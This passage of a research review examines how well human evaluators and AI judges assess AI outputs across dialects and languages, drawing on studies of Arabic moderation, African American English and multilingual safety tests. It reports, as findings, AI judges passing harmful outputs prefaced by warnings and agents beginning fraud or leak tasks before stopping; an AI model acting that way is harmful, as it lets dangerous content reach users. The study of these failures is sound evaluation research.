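The largest effect comes from a study of AI outputs, although participants judged who wrote the texts, not whether they were safe. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave people 60 English articles, half from American publications and half written by GPT-4o. Four readers who did not use language models for writing flagged 56.7% of the AI articles as AI-written, along with 51.7% of the human ones. Five readers who often used them for writing flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and 4.0% of the human ones. The d′ calculated from these rates is 0.13 for the first group, which is close to guessing, and 3.20 for the second.

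The inexperienced readers didn't know which signs mattered and took any fancy word as evidence of AI, while the experienced ones knew the particular words that language models overuse. Comprehension doesn't explain the difference, since all nine readers were native English speakers and the articles required no specialist knowledge.

The researchers began with five readers, noticed that one who used language models daily scored almost perfectly, and recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The first reader's score is weak evidence, because the researchers defined the group after seeing it. The other four provide a fairer test, since nobody knew in advance how well they would do. But this still compares only four people with four others, and experience of editing or copywriting may also have helped the recruits.

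Experience with one model usually carried over to others. Four of the five experienced readers had never used Anthropic's model Claude, and three of those four still caught at least 96.7% of its articles. The fourth relied heavily on a list of overused words that did not fit Claude. This reader's detection rate fell from 96.7% to 80%, and the false-flag rate rose from zero to 30%. Another reader caught every Claude article but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro, a model OpenAI released during the study.

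Experts in a subject are much worse at this task. In one study described in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written and 64% of human-written academic texts, a d′ of about 0.5. In another, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI advice from expert advice. These results are compatible with those of Russell and colleagues, because people can know a field without knowing how language models write. A surgeon may be well placed to notice a dangerous instruction but unable to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Companies therefore need to choose evaluators whose experience is relevant to the specific judgement they will make.

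*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found no ability among the general public to distinguish AI-written from human-written news in 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people. Those who said they were familiar with fake news did somewhat better (r = .35), but their familiarity was self-reported.

Knowledge of a country did not help people recognise false news about it either. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, asked 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries to rate 20 articles about South Africa from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). Ten were real, and GPT-4o had rewritten the other ten to include disinformation. The average distance from the ideal rating, as a share of the maximum possible distance, was 51% for the South Africans and 53% for the others. The South Africans were closer to the ideal on real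 articles (40% against 52%) but further from it on fakes (62% against 55%).

On the original scale, the South Africans rated the real articles 3.41 on average and the fakes 3.49, while the others rated them 2.92 and 3.19. Both groups trusted the fakes slightly more than the real articles, so neither could tell them apart. The groups differed mainly in their criterion, with the South Africans more willing to believe any article. Familiarity would have appeared to help if Schlippe and colleagues had used only real articles, and to do harm if they had used only fakes.

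### Differences between faces and AI outputs

In a face test, participants decide whether they have seen an individual before, whereas evaluators decide whether a new text breaks a rule and can reread it as often as they like. The null result on voices is a reason for caution about applying the face finding to evaluators, because language made no difference once listeners no longer had to learn who was speaking. Crowding might still occur with text; for example, a harmless phrase and a threatening one could seem alike to someone who half knows a dialect, much as two other-race faces can, but this is conjecture. The studies of skin disease and AI-written text are better guides because their participants, like evaluators, classified new items that stayed in front of them.

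People can see other-race faces perfectly well, so their counterpart is an evaluator who follows most of a text but misses a connotation or a code word. Someone who can't read Swahili is a poor parallel because they can't evaluate a Swahili text at all. A study that compares fluent readers with people who can't read the language will find an enormous gap, but it will reveal little about evaluators with partial knowledge. Researchers should instead recruit people who know the language to different degrees.

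Evaluators also have time, guidelines and training. *The effect of training and rater differences on oral proficiency assessment* found that about 20% of the variance in 82 untrained raters' scores for TOEFL recordings was partly due to the raters' backgrounds and attitudes. A short online course greatly reduced this influence among the harshest and most lenient raters. Such training can quickly correct a rater's leniency, but it is less likely to teach them a dialect.

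Tools may even widen a gap in accuracy. In the experiment by Groh and colleagues, the doctors could revise their diagnoses after seeing a suggestion from an AI system that was about equally accurate on all skin tones. On the eight main diseases, the primary-care doctors' first-choice accuracy rose from 13% to 22%, but their disadvantage on dark skin grew by 5 percentage points. The dermatologists' disadvantage did not grow significantly. The researchers suggest that the primary-care doctors knew too little about dark skin to rule out wrong suggestions. An evaluator who relies on machine translation for a half-known dialect could have the same difficulty.

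### What a convincing study needs

To show a familiarity gap in AI evaluation, a study needs crossed groups, ground truth, and separate figures for detection and false flags. None of the main studies from neighbouring fields has all three.

| Study | What people judged | Crossed groups | Known correct answers | Separate results for the two kinds of item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakai and colleagues | Emotion in a voice | Yes | Yes | No, one combined score |
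| Groh and colleagues | Skin disease | No | Yes | No, accuracy only for skin tone |
| Carey and Mannell | Pronunciation | Yes, but one speaker per accent | No | No |
| Russell and colleagues | Human or AI authorship | No | Yes | Yes |
| Schlippe and colleagues | Real or fake news | No | Yes | Yes |

Ground truth is the hardest to obtain. If speakers of dialect A decide which of the A outputs are unsafe, group A may score well only because its members share those speakers' assumptions. Researchers can avoid this by creating items whose correct verdict is known in advance, for instance by taking a safe text and adding an instruction that clearly breaks the policy. Speakers of the dialect would still have to check that the wording is natural.

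The two rates matter because opposite errors can produce the same accuracy. Suppose that group A's 74% on the B outputs comes from equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts. The group might detect 56% of the unsafe texts, missing nearly half of them, and wrongly flag 8% of the safe ones. Or it might detect 92% of the unsafe texts and wrongly flag 44% of the safe ones. Both cases give 74% accuracy and a d′ of about 1.56, but c is 0.63 in the first and −0.63 in the second.

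## Do evaluators make more mistakes in dialects they do not speak?

The most direct evidence so far comes from studies of dialect in which participants, like evaluators, read a text and decide whether it is hateful, offensive or sarcastic. People wrote the texts, mostly on social media, so these studies don't show how anyone judges AI outputs, but an unfamiliar dialect is about as hard to understand in either case. Most of the research concerns Arabic or African American English.

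### Why Arabic is a good test

More than 420 million people speak Arabic, but they don't all understand one another. Bergman and Diab (2022), in *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, describe Arabic as a family of languages. They estimate that a Moroccan and an Egyptian understand each other about as well as a Spaniard and a Romanian. News and contracts use Modern Standard Arabic, which people learn at school and do not use in conversation. On social media, most people write in their own variety, which has no standard spelling.

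Some words and phrases look the same in two dialects but have different meanings. *Yatik al-afya* is a wish for good health in Levantine Arabic but means "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic. *Zamel* is a common slur in Morocco and a type of singing in Yemen. A Moroccan evaluator could therefore flag a blessing or a song, and a Yemeni evaluator could pass a slur, without realizing the mistake.

Arabic speakers also tend to know a little of other Arabic dialects. Many have picked up some Egyptian from the media, for example, and may think they know it better than they do. They can understand much of a text and still misread an important part of it.

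### Moroccan evaluators and posts from ten countries

Bergman and Diab, who worked at Meta, sampled about 3,000 Facebook posts from each of ten countries: Algeria, Egypt, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Yemen. Evaluators living in Morocco had already judged whether each post was hateful. Experts who knew each country and its dialect then judged that country's posts, and the researchers treated the experts' verdicts as the correct answers.

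The Moroccan evaluators were most accurate on Moroccan posts, at 87%. Bergman and Diab give no accuracy figures for the other nine countries, so the size of the gap is unknown.

They also used signal detection theory to estimate the evaluators' cut-off for each country, or how hateful a post had to seem before they would delete it. The evaluators were significantly more lenient with Moroccan posts than with posts from every other country except Saudi Arabia. (A strict evaluator deletes a post on little evidence, which corresponds to a low value of c when "delete" replaces "old" in the formula.) This is similar to the face research, where people need less evidence to call an other-race face familiar.

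Bergman and Diab offer two explanations. The evaluators may have understood the sarcasm and idioms that made a Moroccan post harmless, or they may have given fellow Moroccans the benefit of the doubt. Only the first explanation concerns comprehension. A third possibility is that hateful posts were more common in some countries' samples. An evaluator who expects more hate can reasonably delete a post on less evidence.

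The makeup of the Saudi sample could plausibly explain the Saudi exception. The experts judged that 74% of its Arabic posts were not Saudi, and removing them left only about 350. Modern Standard Arabic, which educated Moroccans read as well as anyone, made up 31% of the sample's content. However, the Algerian sample had nearly as much (27%), and the evaluators were stricter with it.

The accuracy result has a more serious problem. The Moroccan experts agreed with one another on 92% of posts and the Egyptian experts on only 64%, so the Moroccan posts may simply have been easier to judge. If two experts are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

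agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Here p is the accuracy of each expert. Agreement of 92% implies that each is right about 96% of the time, and agreement of 64% implies about 76%. An evaluator as good as a typical Egyptian expert would score about 76% on the Egyptian posts, below the 87% that the Moroccan evaluators achieved on Moroccan ones. The evaluators could therefore have scored highest on the Moroccan posts even if speaking the dialect gave them no advantage.

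Only the Moroccan evaluators judged posts from all ten countries, so the study cannot separate the effect of familiarity with a dialect from the difficulty of the posts. The experts' verdicts are also weak ground truth where the experts disagree with each other on a third of the posts.

### Sarcasm in four dialects

*The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation* (Abu Farha and Magdy, 2022) came closer to a crossed design with ground truth. It used 1,400 Arabic sentences whose writers had stated which dialect they were writing in and whether they meant to be sarcastic, so the correct answers did not depend on evaluators' opinions. The researchers recruited 22 native Arabic speakers through a crowdsourcing platform and collected five verdicts on each sentence. Eleven had grown up speaking Egyptian Arabic, six Levantine, four Maghrebi (the Arabic of Morocco and its neighbours)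 and only one Gulf.

The scores are F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged sentences that really were sarcastic:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

A score of 1 is perfect. The bold figures are for evaluators judging their own dialect.

| Evaluator's dialect | Egyptian text | Levantine text | Gulf text | Maghrebi text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
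| Egyptian (11 people) | **0.60** | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Levantine (6) | 0.64 | **0.41** | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Gulf (1) | 0.61 | 0.41 | **0.40** | 0.60 |
| Maghrebi (4) | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | **0.74** |
| *Share of sentences that were sarcastic* | *25%* | *13%* | *6%* | *39%* |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that evaluators tend to do better in their own dialect or in one they know. They base this partly on comparing scores along a row, which is misleading because F1 depends on how common sarcasm is. An evaluator who detects 70% of sarcastic sentences and wrongly flags 10% of the others in every dialect would have an F1 of about 0.75 on the Maghrebi sentences and 0.42 on the Gulf ones. Maghrebi and Gulf speakers scored close to these figures on their own dialects, so the difference between their scores may have nothing to do with skill.

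Comparing scores within a column is safer, because everyone in it is judging the same dialect. Native speakers were not the sole top scorers on any dialect. Levantine speakers did better than Egyptians on Egyptian text and matched Maghrebi speakers on Maghrebi text, while Egyptians did slightly better than Levantine speakers on Levantine text.

However, Levantine speakers had the highest scores overall and may just have been better at the task. The familiarity gap allows for that and, with four groups, is the average of the four bold scores minus the average of the other twelve, or 0.54 − 0.49 = 0.05. Native speakers therefore had a small advantage, but much of it depends on the one Gulf speaker. Without that person and the Gulf sentences, the gap is about 0.03. The Gulf speaker judged only 62 Gulf sentences, of which three or four would have been sarcastic, so a single different answer could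 have changed the score a lot.

The evaluators' reports of which dialects they knew don't clarify the results. None of the Levantine speakers who judged the Maghrebi sentences claimed to know Maghrebi, yet they scored 0.74. Maghrebi speakers scored 0.41 on Levantine text if they said they did not know the dialect and 0.29 if they said they did. The researchers suggest that some evaluators were guessing or had underestimated what they knew.

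Better evidence for familiarity comes from another part of the study, where the evaluators also had to name the dialect of each sentence. Levantine speakers scored 0.70 on the Egyptian sentences they identified correctly and 0.46 on those they did not. For Maghrebi speakers the figures were 0.66 and 0.48. This suggests that people judge a text better when they recognise its dialect, although sentences in an obvious dialect may also be easier to judge for other reasons. Egyptians judging Gulf sentences showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.13 when they were right about the dialect and 0.35 when wrong.

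Two features of the design could have hidden a larger gap. To take part, evaluators had to answer every question in a screening test correctly, which would have excluded some of the people who struggled most. The standard for sarcasm was also the author's intention, which even a native speaker may miss without context. If everyone finds the task hard, there is less room for the groups to differ.

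### Agreement on strongly dialectal text

Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024), in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, had far more data but no ground truth. They collected 15 sets of verdicts on Arabic sentences that the original researchers had assigned to Arabic speakers without regard to dialect. A language model scored each sentence from 0 for Modern Standard Arabic to 1 for strongly dialectal text. Keleg and colleagues divided the scores into ten bands and calculated how often all the evaluators of a sentence agreed in each band.

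Three of the 15 sets asked evaluators to name the dialect, which is easier when a text is full of dialect words. The other 12 asked about matters such as hate speech, sarcasm or sentiment. In eight of those, full agreement among evaluators fell significantly as the text became more dialectal, often by a large margin. One would expect this if many evaluators could not fully understand the dialectal sentences.

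Other causes could have the same effect. People use dialect for personal and emotional messages, which may be harder to classify in any language. The researchers also didn't correct agreement for chance, so base rates affect it. One of the 15 sets contains the sentences that Abu Farha and Magdy used. In their data, 3% of the standard Arabic sentences were sarcastic, compared with 20% of the dialectal ones. Five people who flagged sentences at random at those rates would all agree on about 86% of the standard sentences (0.97⁵) and 33% of the dialectal ones (0.80⁵).

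When Keleg and colleagues separated the sentences by majority verdict, agreement fell most consistently for those the majority had judged harmless, neutral or not sarcastic. This makes base rates less likely to be the whole explanation. One recognisable insult may be enough for an evaluator who half understands a sentence to call it offensive, but they can't be sure it is harmless without understanding all of it.

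In one set, an Iraqi, an Egyptian and a Libyan judged YouTube comments. One comment had a dialect score of 0.98 and included the words "you insect", and all three labelled it hate speech. The insult is standard Arabic, so they could have agreed without understanding the rest. Cues like this don't always produce agreement. In another set, evaluators disagreed about the sentiment of a sentence containing "I found him disgusting".

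If evaluators relied on cue words, they would agree even when they were wrong. For example, they would all flag a joking insult and all pass a threat that contains no familiar insult. Keleg and colleagues acknowledge this. They also did not know which dialects the evaluators spoke, so their results show where evaluators are likely to have trouble, but not whether native speakers would do better.

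### African American English

The research on African American English mostly concerns texts that outsiders wrongly consider offensive. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in this dialect just means "I saw him yesterday". A toxicity detector trained on human judgments scored the first sentence 95% and the second 6%.

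The researchers tested whether evaluators would be less severe if they knew the dialect of what they were reading. They asked crowdworkers to judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with different workers in each. The first group saw only the tweet. The second also saw its likely dialect and was told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The third had to consider the author's likely race. Each tweet received five judgments in each condition.

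| Workers' information | African American English tweets judged offensive to someone | Judged offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

These are the shares of "yes" answers; workers could also answer "maybe". If "maybe" is scored as half a "yes", naming the dialect reduced the average from 0.55 to 0.44 on the first question. On the second question, only the emphasis on race made a significant difference.

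A few words of context therefore changed people's verdicts, whereas Cruz and colleagues found that instructions to look for individual features did not reduce the other-race effect. But it isn't clear that the verdicts became more accurate, because nobody had established which tweets were really offensive. Someone who knows a little of the dialect might use the label to work out what "his ass" means and so judge better, which would raise d′. Others may have given every tweet the benefit of the doubt, including the abusive ones, or may have been trying not to appear prejudiced, which would only move the criterion. About 75% of the workers described themselves as White, and Sap and colleagues did not compare speakers of the dialect with non-speakers.

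Prejudice may also explain some of the harsh ratings. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a 2022 follow-up in which evaluators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The second result is hard to explain by unfamiliarity with the dialect. To correct for both prejudice and unfamiliarity, a company would have to measure evaluators' attitudes as well as their knowledge of the dialect.

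*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a more recent study by Dorn, Chance and colleagues, did compare speakers with non-speakers. It collected judgments of the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles, about half of which had many features of African American English. Three evaluators were African American speakers of the dialect, and nine did not speak it. The speakers generally saw more emotion in the tweets, whatever the dialect, but non-speakers saw disgust more often in the tweets with many dialect features.

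Non-speakers' verdicts were also more closely associated with the dialect's profanity-based features. This fits the idea that outsiders rely on cue words, because they can easily recognise a swear word but not its tone. Dorn and colleagues mention "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult although it is often banter among African Americans.

Both groups judged both kinds of tweet, so the design was at least partly crossed. However, the researchers used the speakers' judgments as the standard for the strongly dialectal tweets, so speakers were bound to look more accurate than outsiders. They called these labels "silver" because three people cannot represent a community. Four of the twelve evaluators were also authors of the study. The results show that the two groups read the tweets differently, and the profanity finding suggests why, but they don't measure error independently.

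### Misrouted texts in practice

Companies sometimes give evaluators text in dialects they don't understand. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts on automated moderation in languages with few digital resources. One of them, who worked in the industry, said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. Attempts to match texts with the right moderators often failed because the language-identification software was poor. This is one person's account, and it does not include how many mistakes the moderators made.

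In the best-known Arabic case, Meta wrongly removed posts by Palestinians during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which reported in September 2022 that wrongful removals were more common for Arabic content than for Hebrew, relative to the number of users. BSR said one possible cause was that Arabic posts may not have reached reviewers who understood their dialect.

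BSR's report presented misrouting as something for Meta to investigate, alongside the possibility that Meta's automated classifiers made more errors on Palestinian Arabic. Keleg and colleagues cite the report as showing that misrouting contributed to unjust moderation, which is a stronger claim than BSR made. Reviewers also faced up to ten times the normal number of cases on the busiest days. BSR did not compare the decisions of reviewers who knew the dialect with those of reviewers who did not.

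Wrongful removals are easier to find than missed harm, because people can complain when their posts are deleted. The interviews by Shahid and colleagues include examples of harmful language that an outsider might miss. During the violence around Kenya's 2007 election, people used the Swahili word *madoadoa*, meaning "spots", to spread ethnic hatred. By the 2022 election, they had switched to *sipangwi*, the title of a popular song, which means "I am not told what to do". A researcher working on Tamil said that "shuttlecock" was used as an insult for Muslim women who wear the burka. Even a fluent speaker could miss any of these meanings if they came from another region or hadn't followed the latest election.

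The dialect studies provide little information about such misses. Bergman and Diab found that evaluators were stricter with most unfamiliar varieties, and Sap and colleagues studied excessive flagging. Neither result rules out a lower detection rate for coded language. An evaluator who reacts to familiar insults could easily be too strict with rude but harmless texts and too lenient with polite but dangerous ones. AI outputs may more often be polite but dangerous, because a language model can give harmful instructions without insulting anyone.

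### The experiment still to be done

Keleg and colleagues ask for a controlled experiment in which evaluators with known dialects judge the same texts again. The dataset from *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) would make this easier. It contains 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist. All nine evaluators were born in the country whose dialect they spoke, still lived there and held its nationality. An early trial had required only residence, and some participants' verdicts, including those of a foreign national, differed markedly from the others'.

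So far, each evaluator has judged only comments in their own dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga note that further verdicts would allow a comparison between communities. If all nine evaluators judged 300 comments from each dialect, 8,100 verdicts would be needed, of which 2,700 already exist. But three people per dialect are too few to represent its speakers, as the single Gulf speaker in the sarcasm study shows, so recruiting more evaluators would be better than adding more comments.

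It would still be hard to establish which answers are correct. If Moroccans and Saudis disagree about a comment on how women should dress, they may understand it equally well but have different views of what is sexist. Test items with known answers would help, such as pairs of comments that differ only in whether a local expression is a greeting or a threat. Evaluators who know the dialect should be able to tell the two apart whatever their opinions.

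## What do multilingual safety tests show about human and AI judges?

In most multilingual safety tests, an AI judge gives verdicts and native speakers check some or all of them. Unlike the dialect studies, these tests use real AI outputs, and they show how often AI judges and native speakers agree. They provide less evidence about who is right when the two disagree, because most of them treat the native speakers' verdicts as correct.

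### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by government AI safety bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The teams tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and with attempts to get round the models' safeguards (jailbreaking). The report appeared in January 2026, but testing ended around February 2025, so the models are old. A third model acted as the AI judge, and evaluators who knew each language then decided for themselves whether the outputs were acceptable.

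The AI judge and the human evaluators disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). The rate was 5% or lower in English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili. Swahili has far fewer digital resources than Japanese, so a shortage of training text cannot explain this ranking.

The AI judge and the human evaluator disagreed most often when an output began with a warning and then gave harmful content anyway. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model listed the practical requirements and recommended consulting a legal professional. The AI judge accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, while the evaluator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test. This kind of disagreement also occurred in English,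 so it has little to do with language, and the AI judge processed the text correctly but applied the policy differently.

The Japanese team's detailed results for the four categories other than jailbreaking show how one-sided the errors were:

| | Outputs | Unacceptable, according to evaluators | AI judge's misses | AI judge's false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 400 | 81 | 40 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 400 | 30 | 19 | 0 |

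If the evaluators were right, the AI judge had a detection rate of 47% (52 of 111) and a false-flag rate of zero. It called an output unacceptable only when the evidence was strong, which corresponds to a high value of c. Better instructions might therefore help, such as one stating that a warning does not excuse what follows it.

This problem is hard to see from kappa. The AI judge and the evaluators agreed on 90% of the first model's outputs. Chance agreement was about 74%, so kappa was 0.62, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement even though the judge missed half of the unacceptable outputs.

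### Problems with the comparison between languages

The disagreement rates for different languages are not directly comparable. Jailbreaking prompts caused the most disagreement in every non-English test that included them, but the Cantonese and Farsi tests left them out. The French team reports 97% agreement on whether outputs were acceptable, which is hard to reconcile with its overall discrepancy of 8.3%. It also reports 8% disagreement, on two of the three sets of prompts, about whether the model had refused. The 8.3% may therefore include disagreements about refusals as well as safety.

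Some of those disagreements do seem to come from unfamiliarity on the AI judge's part. Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation, perhaps because a blunt "no" would seem impolite, and the AI judge missed refusals that didn't come at the start. In the Japanese test, it missed 159 refusals in 800 outputs.

Some outputs were not in the language being tested. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% in Mandarin. In the Telugu test, more than 75% of one model's answers were in English. A low discrepancy between human and AI judges in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how well the AI judge understands the language.

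The pools of evaluators were small, with only one person each for Farsi and Telugu. The Japanese team also notes that evaluators could see the AI judge's verdicts. Unsure evaluators may have gone along with the judge, which would understate the discrepancies. This could also help explain why the Japanese evaluators never overruled the judge when it rated an output unacceptable. The Korean team found that reading the AI judge's output sometimes led evaluators to reconsider, although their revised judgments may have been more accurate.

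In the Cantonese test, the Canadian team translated the prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts no longer tested misuse. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's work, which had expired in Canada in 2016. Evaluators who understand the language of an output may still need to know which country's rules apply.

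The same evaluator accepted an output that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure and included a disclaimer. The guidelines seemed to require accepting it, but the evaluator found the rule questionable. Evaluators in other languages rejected outputs of this type. The low discrepancy in Cantonese may therefore be partly because the evaluator followed the same lenient reading of the guidelines as the AI judge.

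### Agents are harder to judge

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up exercise that tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. Evaluators had to follow the whole course of a task, including the agent's reasoning and tool use, and decide whether the agent had behaved safely. The tasks concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the agents used simulated tools. Each of the two agents was tested on 156 tasks in each of nine languages.

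Two AI judges gave verdicts on the same tasks. One disagreed with the human evaluators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Both judges were usually more lenient than the evaluators, but in Mandarin they were stricter.

Part of the increase over the first exercise is a matter of arithmetic. People accepted about 79% of outputs in the first exercise but passed only about 35% of tasks in the second. If the AI judge and the evaluators pass the same share p, then:

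discrepancy = (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

If kappa had been 0.6 in both exercises, the more even split of verdicts alone would have raised the discrepancy from about 13% to 18%. That is well below 41%, which would imply a kappa of only about 0.1. The judges and tasks also changed between the exercises, and in the later one the organisers kept the AI verdicts off the evaluators' main sheet, which gave evaluators less opportunity to copy them.

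The disagreements again concerned more than language. An AI judge classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In other tasks, an agent began a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. Human evaluators failed the agent because it had started, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. The evaluators also found some questions hard to judge, such as whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues note that some evaluators marked difficult cases as impossible to assess, while others forced themselves to choose.

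### Studies that found better agreement

Other studies from 2026 seem more encouraging. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) used GPT-4o to judge 60,000 outputs in 12 South Asian languages, and 18 bilingual evaluators checked 3,000 of them. GPT-4o agreed with the evaluators (average kappa of about 0.64) almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.67).

The results ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. With about 250 outputs per language, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.08, so chance could account for much of that range.

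This agreement is no closer than in the joint exercise. The evaluators chose between four labels (safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous), and chance agreement is about 34%, so a kappa of 0.64 means that GPT-4o and the evaluators labelled about a quarter of the outputs differently. In a separate sample of 400, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe outputs that GPT-4o had called safe and 15 harmless ones it had called unsafe. As in the Japanese test, misses outnumbered false flags.

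*BabelSafe* had more people judge each item. Ten native speakers judged each of 20 responses in 13 language settings, and 72.6% of their individual verdicts matched the benchmark's label, compared with 88.1% for simple user requests. The responses were harder to judge because the researchers had written them to fall close to the boundary of a rule. The majority vote of the ten speakers matched the label for 82.7% of responses.

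The labels are AI verdicts, and the researchers kept only the items on which at least four of their five models agreed. That removed many of the cases where an AI judge would have been least reliable. For the other 17% of responses, most of the native speakers contradicted the models or the vote was tied, so some of those labels may be wrong.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared an AI judge with one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 pairs of answers per language. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 in English, 0.63 in Korean and 0.65 in Chinese. When neither the AI nor the human called a tie, they chose the same answer 88% to 93% of the time. But they were judging which answer was more helpful, and a person can do that without noticing that either answer breaks a rule, so the study offers little evidence about judging safety.

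These studies suggest that AI judges agree moderately well with native speakers in widely used languages, and about as well in Korean and Chinese as in English. The studies don't support using an AI judge alone where missing harm would have serious consequences.

### The accuracy of the human evaluators

A discrepancy between two verdicts doesn't show which one is wrong. The 10.6% discrepancy in Mandarin could mean that the evaluators were always right and the AI judge was wrong 10.6% of the time, or the reverse. It could also mean that each was wrong about 5.6% of the time, if their mistakes were independent.

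The evaluators' verdicts seem to have varied. In the Korean test, four evaluators sometimes disagreed significantly, and the same person sometimes gave a different verdict on a second reading. Vij and colleagues compared verdicts on the English and non-English answers to the same prompt. They attribute more than 80% of the mismatches to real differences between the answers, so differences between evaluators could explain up to a fifth. In one case the two answers were similar, but the French evaluator thought the instructions were detailed enough to act on and the English evaluator did not.

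None of these tests had fluent and less fluent evaluators judge the same outputs, so they cannot show whether, or by how much, knowing a language makes an evaluator more accurate. The organisers of the joint exercise could extend it to measure this by asking Mandarin and Cantonese readers to judge the same outputs in both languages, including some gold items. Written Cantonese and Mandarin share much of their vocabulary but differ in grammar, so someone who reads only Mandarin would probably follow part of a Cantonese text.

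### Translation as a substitute

When no evaluator knows the language, researchers sometimes translate the outputs into English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, October 2026) used both translation and evaluators who knew the language. GPT-4o rated how harmful the models' responses were in seven languages. For English, Chinese and Hindi, one native speaker per language also rated 400 responses without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's for 85%, 81% and 78% of the responses, respectively.

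For Igbo, Swahili and two other languages, the researchers used machine translation and other AI judges instead. AI labels for the original responses matched those for the English translations in 72.4% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the experiment and language. For Igbo and Swahili, they added a second translation service, and the labels for the original and both translations all agreed on 60.3% to 85.5% of responses.

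When the three labels differ, they can't all be right, so in the worst case about 40% of responses had at least one wrong label. Even when the labels agree, the AI judge may have missed a local insult in the original, and both translations may have removed it. A native speaker could catch this mistake.

Translation can easily lose connotations. In the joint exercise, an English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, which means "copy". This made the request sound more innocent and affected the answer. Translating an output could soften it in the same way. Coded language is even harder to translate, because a correct translation can miss the threat. *Madoadoa*, a Swahili word that people used to spread ethnic hatred around Kenya's 2007 election, literally means "spots".

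Translation can also make nonsense look sensible. One Telugu output in the joint exercise was incomprehensible, and the evaluator could only estimate a translation. Much of that translation reads like an ordinary biography of a film star. Someone who saw only the English might conclude that the model had made false claims about a person, when it had failed to produce meaningful Telugu.

A safety test may count a nonsensical answer as safe. Nawal and colleagues had an AI system examine the harmless responses that four smaller models gave when they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model cited language difficulties or failed to give a usable answer. A later model with better Chinese or Hindi might answer the same requests harmfully.

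Evaluators who know a language may rely on translation too. Under the *IndicSafe* guidelines, evaluators were to use Google Translate if they needed it, so some of the "bilingual" verdicts may depend partly on machine translation. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri don't say how often evaluators used it. If they had recorded this, they could have compared verdicts made with and without translation.

Machine translation can still help find openly harmful content, such as plainly worded instructions for a crime. If a company can get only a few hours of a speaker's time, it could ask the speaker to check the outputs whose AI labels differ, along with a random sample of those whose labels match. The random sample is needed because a meaning lost in every translation won't make the labels differ.

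## Do non-specialists miss errors that specialists catch?

Translation can make a text readable, but an evaluator may still lack the knowledge to judge it. Suppose a model tells a parent how much liquid paracetamol to give a small child. Some evaluators will not know the safe dose. Others may know the dose but not that the medicine comes in several strengths, so they may miss the danger of an answer in teaspoons that leaves out the strength. Others may accept the answer because it reads like a pharmacy leaflet.

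A reference book would help evaluators who don't know the dose, but it would do little for those who don't know that strength matters, because they wouldn't think to look it up. Evaluators who trust an output because of its style may not look anything up.

### Missing facts

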